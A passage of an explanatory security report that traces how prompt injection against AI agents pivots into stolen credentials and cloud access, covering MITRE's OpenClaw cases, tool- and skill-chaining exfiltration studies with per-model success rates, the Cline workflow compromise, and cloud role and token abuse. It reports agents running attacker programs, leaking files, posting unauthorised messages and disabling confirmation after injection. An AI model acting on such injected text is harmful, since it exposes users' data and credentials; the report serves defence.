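- A separate machine-learning model, the Technique Inference Engine, suggests ATT&CK techniques that often occur together with those already in the flow.
- Analysts can attach reusable tags to blocks, for example to show that a team detected a step or still needs to install a patch.
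- The software recommends mitigations and detection methods that ATT&CK links to the techniques.
- A flow can combine ATT&CK with ATLAS and with MITRE's catalogues of defences and fraud.

The drafting tools save time, but they make it easier to mix evidence with guesses. A technique that often accompanied another in past attacks may not have occurred in this one, so teams should label an accepted suggestion "supposed" until someone finds a trace of it. Cunningham and Robbins tell teams to check drafts against the source material. The shop could define "observed", "demonstrated" and "supposed" as tags to keep the distinction visible on every block.

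A draft is also only as reliable as the report it is based on. The centre's guide to *Cyber Threat Intelligence* advises analysts to consider how the report's writers collected their data, how close they were to the events, and how complete and how old the report is, then assign a level of confidence.

### MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw

In February 2026, MITRE (2026) applied its catalogue to OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent in the MATRA example. It wrote up four cases, all reported within ten days, and combined their attack paths in one graph.

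| Date | Way in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Control pages left open to the internet | Credentials for connected services, and full control inside the agent's container |
| 26 January | A poisoned add-on, or "skill", in a public registry | The attacker's code runs on the user's computer |
| 1 February | A link that the user clicks | Commands run on the host computer, outside the sandbox |
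| 3 February | A web page that the agent reads | Lasting instructions in the agent's system prompt, and remote control |

In the January case, a researcher found hundreds of open control pages. The agent's configuration file contained credentials for other applications, and the chat window accepted instructions from anyone who opened it. The poisoned skill contained a hidden prompt that led the agent to run code.

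The link attack relied on ordinary web flaws more than on persuading the model. The malicious page made the victim's browser send a request to OpenClaw's gateway, the program that handles the agent's connections. The attacker could then change the agent's configuration, turn off the requirement for user confirmation and escape the sandbox. In the last case, researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer imitated the markers that OpenClaw uses to control its model. The model then called a tool that ran a script, which planted instructions that later sessions would read.

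MITRE reports that the investigation produced seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw". Its table includes several entries that were not among the autumn 2025 additions, such as harvesting credentials through an agent's tools, destroying data through tool calls, and Escape to Host, in which an attacker breaks out of a container. "Unique" seems too strong for at least some of them, because ATT&CK had an Escape to Host technique for ordinary containers years earlier, and any agent with a tool that can delete files could destroy data.

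MITRE most often saw direct and indirect prompt injection, AI Agent Tool Invocation and changes to an agent's configuration. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) says that the team deduced "chokepoint techniques" from the mapped paths. A choke point is a step shared by many paths, so blocking it closes them all. A frequent technique is not necessarily a choke point. In MITRE's summary of the link attack, the attacker reaches the configuration through the browser without any prompt injection, so even a perfect defence against injection would leave that path open.

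Frequency is still a reasonable guide to where defenders should look first, but the report was least helpful on the link attack. Its table lists the mitigations for the main steps of that attack (malicious links, Escape to Host and configuration changes) as "still under investigation". An owner who deployed every mitigation in the table could still have been exposed to the attack.

### Where the form can mislead

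A narrative, like a kill chain, follows only one path. The Jira record ends with stolen tickets, but Willison, summarizing the same research, mentions that the attacker could also alter data inside the company's system. A company that read only the ATLAS record might stop the assistant from posting replies to customers and think the problem was fixed, even though the assistant's tools could still edit internal tickets.

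Technique labels can also make a weak step look well supported. Suppose the shop's analyst writes that the attacker uses the stolen database password from the container. ATT&CK has a technique for using valid accounts, with a long record of real attacks, but the step is still impossible in the shop. The fourth item in the template, the permission or flaw, shows whether an attacker could carry out the step in the system being analyzed.

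The same problem affects defences. A study of 144 Windows detection rules, summarised on the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* page, concludes that matching rules to ATT&CK techniques does not show the depth or quality of the coverage. A chart would mark a technique as covered even if the rule detects only one variant of it.

MITRE's OpenClaw report uses maturity as a proxy for real-world likelihood. The label separates techniques that attackers have used from those that have only worked in a laboratory. It doesn't show how often attackers use a technique or how often they succeed, since one confirmed incident is enough for Realized. It also does little to rank the techniques in the OpenClaw table, because every labelled one is either Demonstrated or Realized.

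The number of case studies in ATLAS does not measure how often attacks happen. It rose from 33 to 57 between autumn 2025 and May 2026, but over roughly the same period MITRE was running a project to expand the catalogue and had made it easier for outsiders to submit cases. Researchers also prefer popular new products, which may explain why four OpenClaw cases, all from security researchers, appeared in ten days. A company that loses data may never publish anything about it, or even notice.

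Even the numbers within a case study can be unreliable. According to MITRE's summary, the poisoned OpenClaw skill was downloaded more than 4,000 times in an hour, but the researchers had exploited flaws in a programming interface to create false trust in the skill. The download count may therefore overstate how many people installed it. To estimate how often attackers try prompt injection against its own assistant, the shop would have to count attempts in its tickets over a fixed period and allow for those it failed to recognise.

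## From a hijacked tool call to a stolen credential

The shop's route B begins with a few lines of text in a ticket and ends with a job running under a production-admin role. The attacker uses each thing they control to obtain the next. Security analysts call each of these steps a pivot.

### What counts as a pivot

A pivot is a step that uses one thing the attacker controls to gain control of another. An attacker controls something if they can decide what it does or act through it. Examples of things an attacker can control are a running program, a tool's next call and a working token.

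An attacker who reads the shop's customer records has caused the harm at the root of the tree, but cannot use the records to operate any other part of the shop's systems. A password is also only text, but the attacker can log in with it, so stealing one is a pivot.

Privilege escalation gives the attacker more power in the same place, while lateral movement takes the attacker to another place, such as a different computer, network or user's account. The link attack that MITRE described escalates privileges by turning off OpenClaw's requirement for user confirmation. The Morris II worm moves laterally without escalation when it spreads from one email assistant to another with similar permissions.

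A single step can be both privilege escalation and lateral movement. When the shop's pipeline accepts the stolen token, the attacker moves from the container into the production network and swaps a role that can read two stores for one with administrator rights. Reading the token is also a pivot, but it is neither escalation nor lateral movement, because the attacker stays in the same container under the same role and gains only a credential that works elsewhere. An analyst who looked only for those two could overlook that read.

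### Four ways to gain more than one tool call

A successful injection gives the attacker influence over the assistant's next tool call. The attacker can go further in four ways, each of which depends on a condition that the owner can remove.

| Way of gaining more | Precondition | Control that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool's own permissions | The tool can do more than the current task needs | Code outside the model limits each call to the current task |
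| Combining harmless tools | One session can read outside content, read private data and send data out | Keep one of those abilities out of the session, or have the software require approval before anything goes out |
| Passing instructions on | Another agent or a later session reads the text and has permissions that the original one lacked | While an agent handles the text, it has only the permissions of the text's source |
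| Running code beside secrets | The code can read credentials, or change files that a more powerful program will load | Run the code where it can reach no credentials and shares no storage with such programs |

Route A relies on a tool's own permissions, as did the attack on Atlassian's Jira tools. In the shop, the look-up tool's code has to check who sent the ticket and limit look-ups to that customer. If the developers set this limit only in the model's instructions, an injected instruction could override it.

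### Tools that are safe alone but not together

An agent might have one tool that reads web pages, another that reads local files and a third that sends email. A reviewer could reasonably approve each of them, because the web reader cannot open private files, the file reader sends nothing off the computer, and the email tool has no data of its own.

The output of an agent's tools all goes into the same model input, so an instruction on a web page can lead the agent to call the file reader. The file's contents then enter that input too, and the model can copy them into an email to the attacker, even though every tool has stayed within its permissions. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to applications that use the Model Context Protocol, calls this connector chaining and cites a case in which a file reader and a network tool together leaked private code from GitHub.

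To find out how common the ingredients are, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 public MCP servers. A language model and three human reviewers classified the tools from their descriptions, and the researchers then ran the candidates to see what they really did. They confirmed that 1,062 tools, or 8.7%, could do at least one of the three jobs in the chain:

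- 487 could bring in outside content.
- 406 could read private data.
- 190 could send data out.

Only 19 tools could do more than one of these jobs, and only two could do all three, so a reviewer looking for a single tool capable of the whole attack would pass nearly everything. Yet there are about 37.6 million ways to pick one tool for each job. Nobody installs all these tools together, but people can't check that many combinations one by one. The true share of tools usable in an attack may also be higher, because about 30% of the servers needed outside accounts that the researchers could not easily get.

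Zhao and colleagues then built ten chains from popular tools and ran each one ten times in the coding application Cursor, with automatic approval switched on. In each run, the user made an ordinary request that brought the attacker's text into the model's input. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 runs succeeded. The most successful chain, which joined a web reader, a file reader and Gmail, worked eight times. The chain that never worked had to leak work plans by creating a folder in a music collection. The researchers think agents are easier to steer when the tools plausibly belong to the same task.

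The choice of model also mattered. The researchers ran the web, file and email chain in five applications, using three wordings of the attack five times each. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted the attack in all 75 runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75. The researchers conclude that a given model behaves similarly in different applications. The GPT-4.1 results don't fit this well, since that model leaked data in nine of 15 runs in OpenAI's Codex and in none of 15 in Cline, another coding assistant. The wordings were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapts them might still succeed against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

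An attacker who can supply a tool has more options. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, ran 2,000 attacks on agents using 405 tools, some of them malicious, and report success rates of up to 75.83%. One of their attacks, tool transfer, uses a relay tool that returns a message saying it is out of service and directing the agent to a replacement, which carries out the attack. A reviewer who examined the relay tool alone would find only a misleading message. Zhang and colleagues found stronger models more vulnerable, because they are better at calling tools and following instructions. This does not necessarily contradict the perfect scores of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the two studies used different attacks and models.

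### Two unsafe pairs among 1,587 skills

Many agents also use skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and reference files that the agent loads for a particular kind of task. Users often install skills written independently by different authors. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that maps how skills could pass data to one another. The scanner reports a path only if using the skills as documented would carry the data along it and the last action exceeds what the user authorised.

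The researchers took 1,587 skills from the 75 most-starred GitHub repositories that contain any, and checked each skill against all the others. They found two unsafe combinations, involving four skills. Their scan of individual skills had flagged none of the four.

A hijacked tool call can lead to a stolen credential in one further step when an agent combines a skill that monitors news feeds with a diagnostic skill that tests connections and has access to a login token. An attacker publishes a feed item containing a web address and text that presents it as the one to test. The agent passes the address to the diagnostic skill, which sends its token there. In sandbox tests with a fake token, the attack worked in five of 12 runs with GPT-5.2-Codex and six of 12 with GLM-5.

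The counts of two and 37.6 million combinations aren't directly comparable, because Zhao and colleagues counted tools with the necessary abilities, while Gandhi and colleagues counted combinations of tools that are linked in normal use. Their scanner caught 99.6% of the risky sets in a benchmark of constructed cases, but nobody knows how many real combinations it missed, so two is best treated as a minimum.

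### Text that reaches a later session or another agent

The other unsafe combination pairs a skill that searches past conversations with one that posts on Slack. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a GitHub issue that the agent reads. Even if nothing happens at first, the instruction stays in the session log. When the user later asks about earlier work, the history skill returns the log word for word, and this time the agent can post on Slack. GPT-5.2-Codex sent an unauthorised message in two of 12 runs, and in the other ten it recognised the injection and told the user. GLM-5 followed the instruction in seven of 12.

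The session that read the issue never needed access to Slack, so an analyst who checked only that session's permissions would have found nothing wrong. Gandhi and colleagues also found five weaknesses in individual skills that let outside text become instructions for later sessions.

In the Slack combination, the original skill posted through shell commands, which the user had approved in advance, so individual messages needed no further approval. The researchers recommend a replacement that posts through a separate tool, so the user can require approval for messages without having to approve every shell command. They consider skills that merely instruct the model to ask first a partial fix, because injected text can override that instruction.

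Text can also pass directly between agents with different permissions. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026), based on interviews with ten AI governance practitioners and a survey of 370 executives, reports that agents in companies usually run with the access of whoever created them. One interviewee, who works in healthcare, pointed out that if a colleague with access to patient data creates an agent and shares it, everyone who uses the agent gets that access too. The same applies to another agent that sends it requests. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells governance software, and their interviewees described worries rather than incidents. The mechanism is still credible because it is a confused deputy problem, in which the agent uses its creator's permissions for someone who lacks them.

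The shop could create this problem by adding an operations agent that reads the assistant's ticket summaries and can change cloud settings. If the assistant copied a customer's instruction into a summary, the instruction would reach an agent that no customer can contact directly. The software could prevent the problem by reducing the operations agent's privileges to the customer's while it reads the summary, but only if the summary were still labeled as containing text from a customer.

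### Running code beside secrets

If a model has a tool that runs code, an attacker who can influence the model can try to make it run a program. The model may refuse, but once the program is running, the model's training doesn't limit what the program can do. The program can read anything its environment can read, which in the shop includes the whole secrets store.

Moving the credentials elsewhere does not always protect them. If the attacker's program can change a file that a more powerful program will load, the attacker can run code in that second program's environment. This indirect route existed at Cline, an open-source coding assistant, in the winter of 2025–26.

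On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added a workflow (an automated job on GitHub) in which Claude examined new issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone with a GitHub account can file. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan), and *Post-mortem*, the project's own account (Rizwan, 2026), agree on how an attacker could have exploited the workflow.

The workflow's GitHub permissions let it read the code and write to issues, but not change the code. The only secret it could access directly was the key for using Claude. However, Claude could run shell commands, and the workflow put the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt. The workflow also shared a cache with the job that published test versions of Cline every night. The cache stored software components so that jobs didn't have to download them each time, and any workflow on the repository's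 main branch could write to it.

| Step | What the attacker gains | What allows it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An issue's title contains instructions | Influence over Claude | Anyone with a GitHub account can start the workflow | Demonstrated in a copy |
| 2. Claude runs a program | Code running in the issue workflow | The shell tool | Demonstrated in a copy |
| 3. The program replaces files in the cache | Influence over what the nightly job loads | The shared cache | Supposed |
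| 4. The nightly job loads the files | Code running in the nightly job | The job's use of the cache | Supposed |
| 5. The code reads the publishing tokens | The power to publish as Cline | The tokens available to the job | Supposed |
| 6. Someone publishes a version with the npm token | Code running on users' computers | A token that Cline failed to revoke | Observed |

Khan tested the injection on a copy of the repository with his own key, and Claude ran his program in every attempt. He used Cline's settings and his earlier research on GitHub's cache to infer how an attacker could get from there to the tokens.

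Khan describes the move from the issue workflow to the nightly job as a pivot. It is lateral movement because the attacker would reach a different job, and privilege escalation because they would gain the power to publish software, having started in a workflow that could not change the code. The tokens for publishing test versions could also publish full releases, because two of the three distribution sites tied tokens to the publisher rather than to a particular product, and on the third, npm, Cline used the same package for test versions and full releases. Khan notes that Cline had recently celebrated five million installations.

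### What the attacker at Cline actually did

Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the developers. He published it on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, Cline removed the vulnerable workflows and began replacing its tokens.

Someone may already have used the route. Between 31 January and 3 February, the nightly job failed in a way that suggests altered cache files, and Khan suspects the intruder used a tool that Khan himself had released. On 10 February, an anonymous correspondent told him they had working credentials for Cline. Cline assured him the next day that it had revoked every token, but it had deleted the wrong npm token, and the management page the team checked did not list the one still in use.

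On 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm. The only change from the previous version was an added installation step that put OpenClaw on the user's computer. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. Rizwan reports no unauthorised versions of the VS Code or JetBrains extensions, no changes to the source code and no theft of user data. The JetBrains extension had its own repository and credentials, so this route could not have reached it.

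Rizwan calls the added software benign, and Plate (2026), in *Supply chain attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, considers the overall impact low. These are fair descriptions of the damage, but OpenClaw can run commands, so installing it without the owner's knowledge carries some risk.

The evidence for the last step, the use of a stolen token to publish an unauthorised release, is strong. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a public security advisory, attributes the release to a compromised publishing token. The security firm StepSecurity found that someone had uploaded the version by hand from a user account, whereas earlier releases came from the automated pipeline. Neither finding shows how that person got the token. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* states only that the attacker "reportedly" exploited the issue workflow, and Khan presumes the same. Rizwan explains what an attacker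 could have done but doesn't claim that this one did it. The evidence that a prompt injection led to the theft is therefore weaker.

Cline's repairs address different steps of the attack. Removing the AI workflow closed one way into the cache, but any other workflow that ran a stranger's code could have opened another, so Cline also stopped using the cache in every job that handles publishing credentials. It replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a check that the release comes from the project's own GitHub workflow. An attacker can no longer steal an npm token and use it two weeks later, though code running inside the release job might still be able to publish. When Cline revokes a credential, it now tests the credential directly instead of relying on a management page.

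### Can a person be a pivot?

Suppose the shop lets its assistant post notes to the engineers. An attacker's ticket causes the assistant to report that customer look-ups are failing and request access to the production database for the container. An engineer believes the note and grants the access. The database password in the secrets store can now be used from the container, where it was previously useless.

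The engineer counts as a pivot even though the attacker never controls her and she can refuse, ask a colleague or check whether look-ups are really failing. A model also follows injected instructions only some of the time, and analysts still count a hijacked tool call as something the attacker has gained. The chance that she refuses belongs in the tree as a probability because it affects how likely the step is to succeed.

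The step is more accurately described as a pivot, with the engineer as the means, because the attacker uses a note they control to gain working access to a database. If the engineer habitually did whatever the assistant asked, the attacker would in effect have gained her permissions as well, and the analyst should list them. If the note had only led her to send the attacker one customer's record, there would have been harm but no pivot, because the attacker could do nothing new afterwards.

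An attacker can use a person's permissions without having to persuade them of anything. This happened to the support engineer in the Jira attack, so training staff to spot suspicious requests would not have helped.

If an action requires a person's approval, the attack needs both the injection and the approval, which an attack tree shows as an AND node. If staff would approve nine out of ten malicious requests, the requirement removes only a tenth of the risk. Zhao and colleagues do not count confirmation as a reliable defence, partly because some applications let agents act without it. Approval is more useful when the person sees the exact data and the recipient, because the assistant's own summary may be text that the attacker wrote.

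## From a credential to the cloud account

When the shop's assistant runs an attacker's program in its container, that program can do whatever the container's cloud role allows. The role has no administrator rights, so an attacker who wants the customer records by route B has to move from that role to the production-admin role. Each step depends on settings in the cloud account, most of which would matter just as much if the shop had no language model.

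### Roles and the metadata service

A cloud role usually has two sets of rules. The permissions policy lists what a program acting under the role can do, such as read a particular data store. The trust policy lists who may act under the role, which can be a person, a program, another role or one of the cloud provider's own services. For example, when customers give a role to the code-running tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS), AWS tells them to add a trust policy that names the Amazon service behind the tool.

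A role has no password. A program running under it gets temporary credentials, often from a metadata service, an internal web address that answers requests from the machine. This saves developers from storing a password in their code, but the service can't distinguish their program from an attacker's on the same machine. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that "any code or actor" inside the virtual machine can obtain the role's credentials.

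An attacker can reach the metadata service by running code on the machine, as in the shop, or by server-side request forgery (SSRF), which means getting a program on the machine to fetch a web address of the attacker's choice. Newer metadata services require callers to get a session token first, using a type of request that an attacker often can't send through SSRF. This stops many forged requests, but not an attacker's own code, which can send any request the developers' code could. The owner has to reduce the role's permissions or remove the role to defend against that code.

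Temporary credentials expire, after an hour in one of AWS's examples, which limits how long an attacker can use copies of them on another computer. But an attacker whose program is still running on the original machine can request new ones from the metadata service.

### When one role can act as another

Role chaining means using one role to get the credentials of another. The second role's trust policy must accept the first, and the first usually also needs permission to make the request. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (Sitharaman, Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a simulated AWS organisation with 250 users and 45 roles. A developer called Alice should be able to reach only development data, but her Developer role can act as a PowerUser role, which can read the production database. Twelve users had such a path to production resources. Removing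 the link between the two roles would close Alice's path. A weaker option would be to require a person to approve that step.

A user can sometimes get the same result without acting as the second role directly. Sitharaman and colleagues mention users who can both start machines and assign roles to them. Such a user can start a machine under a role more powerful than their own and then work from that machine. A reviewer who only searched the trust policies for Alice's name would miss this. The owner can prevent it by limiting which roles each user may assign.

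Role chaining can also reduce an agent's permissions. AWS recommends that before an agent uses a tool, its code should request a role with a session policy, a limit that applies only to the credentials issued for that request. The company's security team can also attach a permission boundary, a standing limit on what the role can ever do. A request then has to fall within all three:

effective permissions = role's policy ∩ session policy ∩ permission boundary

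If a role can read the shop's help articles and its secrets store, but the session policy allows only the articles, a tool with the session's credentials can't read a secret, whatever an injected instruction tells the model to request. But the agent's own code supplies the session policy, so an attacker running a program in the same environment could take the agent's original credentials from the metadata service and request the role again without the policy. The permission boundary would still apply, provided the agent's role can't change it. Session policies therefore protect an agent with fixed tools much better than one with a general script tool, unless the scripts run in a separate environment.

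### Secrets stores, build pipelines and delegated tokens

Many systems do not accept cloud roles, so programs access them with passwords or keys kept in a secrets store. To reach one of these systems, an attacker needs a role that can read the secret and a place from which that secret works. The owner can limit each role to the secrets it needs, and limit where each credential works. On Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for hosting agents, AWS gives agents their own identities, which they use to access stored credentials, so the owner can give two agents access to different secrets.

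A build pipeline needs powerful permissions because it installs software in production. To exploit them, an attacker has to start or alter a job that runs under a role with more permissions than the attacker already has. The owner can restrict the role's trust policy to jobs from a particular repository and branch, and can require a person to approve a job before it reaches production. Cline adopted a similar check on the origin of its releases after someone published one with a stolen token.

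The owner also has to protect everything that can send commands to the pipeline. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains this with the clean source principle, which holds that whatever a system's security depends on must be as trustworthy as the system itself. The shop violates this principle because a container that runs programs in response to strangers' tickets can send commands to production.

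OAuth is a standard that lets one application use another on a user's behalf without knowing the user's password. The user approves the connection once, and the application receives an access token and often a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens later. The token's scopes limit which functions the application can use. A thief can usually use a stolen token without a password or a second login step, because the user has already completed those checks. The token must still be valid, have scopes the thief can use, and work from the thief's location. The owner can narrow the scopes, accept the token only from known network addresses, or revoke it.

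Delegated tokens can be safer for an agent than a shared account. AWS describes how AgentCore can pass the user's identity through the agent, so that tools act with that user's permissions. An injected instruction could then access only what the user can access. This would have helped little in the Jira attack, because the user was a support engineer who could read everyone's tickets.

### From the shop's container to the production-admin role

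Suppose the shop's container gets its credentials from a metadata service. Route B then involves five moves within the cloud account:

| Move | What allows it | Setting that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| From the attacker's program to the container's role | The metadata service gives the role's credentials to any program in the container | Run scripts in a container that has no role |
| From the container's role to the pipeline token | The role has permission to read the secrets store | Remove that permission |
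| From the token to a pipeline job | The pipeline accepts the token from anywhere in the cloud account | Accept orders only from the developers' code repository |
| From the job to the production-admin role | The role's trust policy accepts any pipeline job | Accept only jobs built from approved code |
| From the production-admin role to the customer records | The role has permission to read the database | Use a role that can install software but can't read records |

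The setting in the last row is weaker than it looks. If a role can replace the software in production, an attacker with that role can install a program that reads the records. The shop would do better to block one of the earlier moves.

The container's role has no permission to act as the production-admin role, whose trust policy accepts only the pipeline. A reviewer who checked the shop's roles for chains like Alice's would therefore find no connection between these two. The stored token does connect them, but a list of roles doesn't show what the token can do.

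The attacker also has to work from inside the account for most of this. The script tool returns its output to the model, so the model could copy the container's temporary credentials into a reply to the attacker. The attacker might then use them from their own machine to read the secrets store, unless the shop accepts that role only from its own network. But neither secret would work from the attacker's machine, so the attacker would have to return to the container to send commands to the pipeline.

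AWS advises giving an agent's role no more privileges than the users who can invoke it. Anyone who can send the shop a ticket can invoke the assistant, so under this rule the container's role should at most be able to read the help articles.

### Copilot Studio's route to an internal database

Copilot Studio is a Microsoft product for building custom chatbots. In 2024, the security firm Tenable found that one of the product's features could reach Microsoft's internal cloud services. Tenable's *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio* describes a chatbot that sends a web request whenever a user types a certain phrase. The researchers built the chatbot and chose the request's address themselves, so this was server-side request forgery (SSRF) and involved no prompt injection.

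Microsoft's filter blocked requests to sensitive internal addresses, and its metadata service refused requests that appeared to have been forwarded. The researchers found ways around both. The metadata service then returned a token for the chatbot service's managed identity, which is roughly Microsoft's equivalent of a role. With that token they found an internal database and could get its master keys, which allowed them to read and change its contents.

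The database accepted connections only from Microsoft's infrastructure. The chatbot was part of that infrastructure, so the researchers sent their requests through it. The shop's pipeline has the same weakness, because its trusted network includes a machine that executes instructions from outsiders.

The researchers tested the flaw from several customer accounts and confirmed that customers shared the infrastructure. No other customer's data seemed immediately accessible, and Tenable does not claim to know how much damage an attacker could have done with the database.

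Tenable reported the flaw on 21 June 2024, and Microsoft rated it critical. According to SecurityWeek, Microsoft announced on 6 August that it had fully mitigated the flaw, which it said let a logged-in attacker bypass SSRF protection. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio SSRF* (2024) adds that the fixes covered all affected services and regions and required no action from customers. Neither Tenable nor SecurityWeek reports whether Microsoft also reduced the identity's access to the database. If it didn't, an attacker who found another way to reach the metadata service could get the same database access.

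### The Salesloft Drift breach

Drift is a website chat product owned by Salesloft, which sells software to sales teams. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, a service for storing customer records and support cases, and Drift held OAuth tokens for those connections.

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, according to Salesloft's *Trust Center*. During that time, the intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows. The intruder then entered Drift's AWS environment and took customers' OAuth tokens.

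In Google's account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the intruder then used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The intruder searched this data for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a cloud database service. Google's investigators think the main aim was to collect credentials. SpecterOps points out that many companies keep such credentials in Salesforce case notes and custom fields, so a single stolen token could give an intruder access to several other systems.

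Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had publicly confirmed by September that the breach affected them. The number of companies that lost data could lie anywhere between those two figures. Salesloft dates the whole intrusion from 22 March to 5 September 2025.

The early steps are less certain than the later ones. In September 2025, nobody had established how the intruder got into the GitHub account. SpecterOps says the intruder moved from GitHub to AWS using access keys stored with the code, but describes parts of its reconstruction as "informed speculation". Mandiant's final summary partly supports this explanation, reporting that the intruder used Salesloft's GitHub tokens to look for secrets, and stole code and secrets held in environment variables.

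The breach was wider than first reported. Salesloft initially said customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. The email tokens worked only for accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift, so the intruder could not use them to read a company's other mailboxes.

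Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Customers who had connected other services with their own keys had to revoke those keys themselves. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September.

A restriction on network addresses could have helped. Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known list of addresses, and that they should treat any other successful connection with a Drift token as suspect. Accepting Drift's tokens only from that list would have blocked traffic from the malicious addresses Salesloft published, several of which belonged to Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. The restriction would not stop an intruder who could send requests from Drift's own servers.

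Neither Google nor Salesloft reported any prompt injection. The intruder did not have to manipulate the chatbot, but could take from each customer only what that customer had allowed the chatbot to access. The same Salesforce permissions would have limited the theft if an attacker had hijacked one customer's chatbot through prompt injection, though that attack would probably have affected only that customer. The intruder got many customers' tokens at once by entering through Drift's cloud environment. In either case, a company that had given Drift narrower permissions would have lost less.

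### Default permissions on hosted agent platforms

Drift's customers chose to connect it to Salesforce, but some agent-hosting platforms give agents broad access by default. Unit 42, the security firm Palo Alto Networks' research team, examined the defaults on Google's and Amazon's platforms. Palo Alto Networks sells products that find excessive permissions, but Google and Amazon both responded to the findings, and neither seems to have disputed the reported permissions.

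Unit 42's *Double Agents* is about the Agent Engine of Vertex AI, Google's AI platform. By default, an agent there ran under a service agent, an identity that Google creates and manages. The researchers deployed their own agent with a tool that fetched this identity's credentials from the metadata service. With those credentials, they could read every storage bucket in the customer's project and download private software images belonging to Google. The OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, appeared on 31 March 2026. The word "exploited" in the title refers to the researchers' demonstration.

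Some limits did hold. The credentials had OAuth scopes for Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not edit those scopes. But access also requires a matching permission, and the default identity had none in those services. Google also confirmed that the identity could not alter Google's production images, so an attacker could not have planted code in other customers' agents this way.

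Google revised its documentation to explain which identities Vertex AI uses, and recommended that customers replace the default identity with one of their own that has only the permissions the agent needs. It also changed how agents are deployed, so the researchers' original code may no longer work. Unit 42 does not report that Google reduced the default identity's permissions. The security firm XM Cyber had found other ways for users with few permissions to take over Vertex AI's service agents. Google replied that the services were "working as intended", and XM Cyber wrote that the configuration was still the default. VPNCentral's *Vertex AI Agent Engine default permissions exposed a path* reports that Google's setup guide now recommends agent identity, which lets customers set permissions for each agent separately, though they still have to configure it themselves.

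On Amazon's AgentCore, the broad permissions came from a starter toolkit that creates a role for each new agent. Unit 42 found that the role applied to the whole AWS account. An agent could do the following to any other agent in the account:

- read or change its memory
- download its software image
- start it and send it requests
- run code in its code interpreter, which might have a more powerful role

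To read another agent's memory, an attacker also needed the memory's identifier, which is hard to guess. The researchers found that identifier in the other agent's software image, which the same role let them download. The permission to read images therefore removed the only obstacle to reading the memories. A reviewer who looked at each permission separately might have thought the memories reasonably safe.

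AWS responded with a warning in its documentation that the default roles are for development and testing. It told Unit 42 that customers should never use them in production and should instead create their own narrower roles. A team that builds a prototype with the toolkit and then puts it into service will still keep the broad role unless someone remembers to replace it.

Unit 42 also found that AgentCore's metadata service did not require a session token, so an SSRF flaw in an agent could have exposed the credentials of its role. AWS changed the default, and agents newly deployed since 14 February 2026 use only the version that requires a token. Customers can turn off the old version on existing agents. AgentCore's browser and code-interpreter tools support both versions, except in accounts that first used the platform after that date, where they require the token. This requirement adds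 little protection for a code interpreter, because code running inside it can get a token. The same research showed that the interpreter's isolated mode was not fully cut off from the outside, and AWS corrected its description of the mode.

### How much of this is ordinary cloud security?

Most of these steps are not specific to AI, and the controls are the usual ones for cloud security. Metadata services, role chains, stored keys and stolen OAuth tokens were problems for cloud security teams before anyone connected a language model to them. The Copilot Studio attack exploited a web flaw, and the Drift intruder got in through a code repository. In the shop example, every move in the table would work the same way if the attacker had got into the container through a bug in the ticket software.

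The model mainly changes how the attacker gets in. Without it, the shop's attacker would need a flaw that lets a ticket run code, but now an instruction in the ticket may be enough, even though every component works as designed. Any public service that runs its users' programs has the same exposure, but its operators expect hostile code and give the service almost no permissions, whereas the shop's developers thought they were building a support assistant.

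The model also makes it harder to decide which permissions a program needs. In an ordinary application, an engineer can read the code, list its cloud requests, and allow only those. AWS argues that this doesn't work for agents, because the code shows which tools the model can use, but not which it will use or how. It advises customers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow. The engineer then has to consider the worst the agent could do with each permission, whether because of an injection or because it mistook production data for temporary files.

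AWS points to two further differences. Developers often let coding assistants use their own credentials, which may include administrator rights that their employer granted assuming a person would think before deleting anything. An agent can also make thousands of requests in seconds. The second point is weaker because any script can do that, although a script makes only the requests that someone wrote into it.

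One control does depend on knowing that a request comes from an agent. The MCP servers that AWS runs label every request they pass on. A company can use the label to stop agents from deleting data while still allowing its staff to do so. The label is missing if the agent calls the cloud directly through a command line. An attacker who can run programs in the agent's environment could also call the cloud this way, and would then be restricted only by the limits on the role.

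## Attack graphs and their automatic generation

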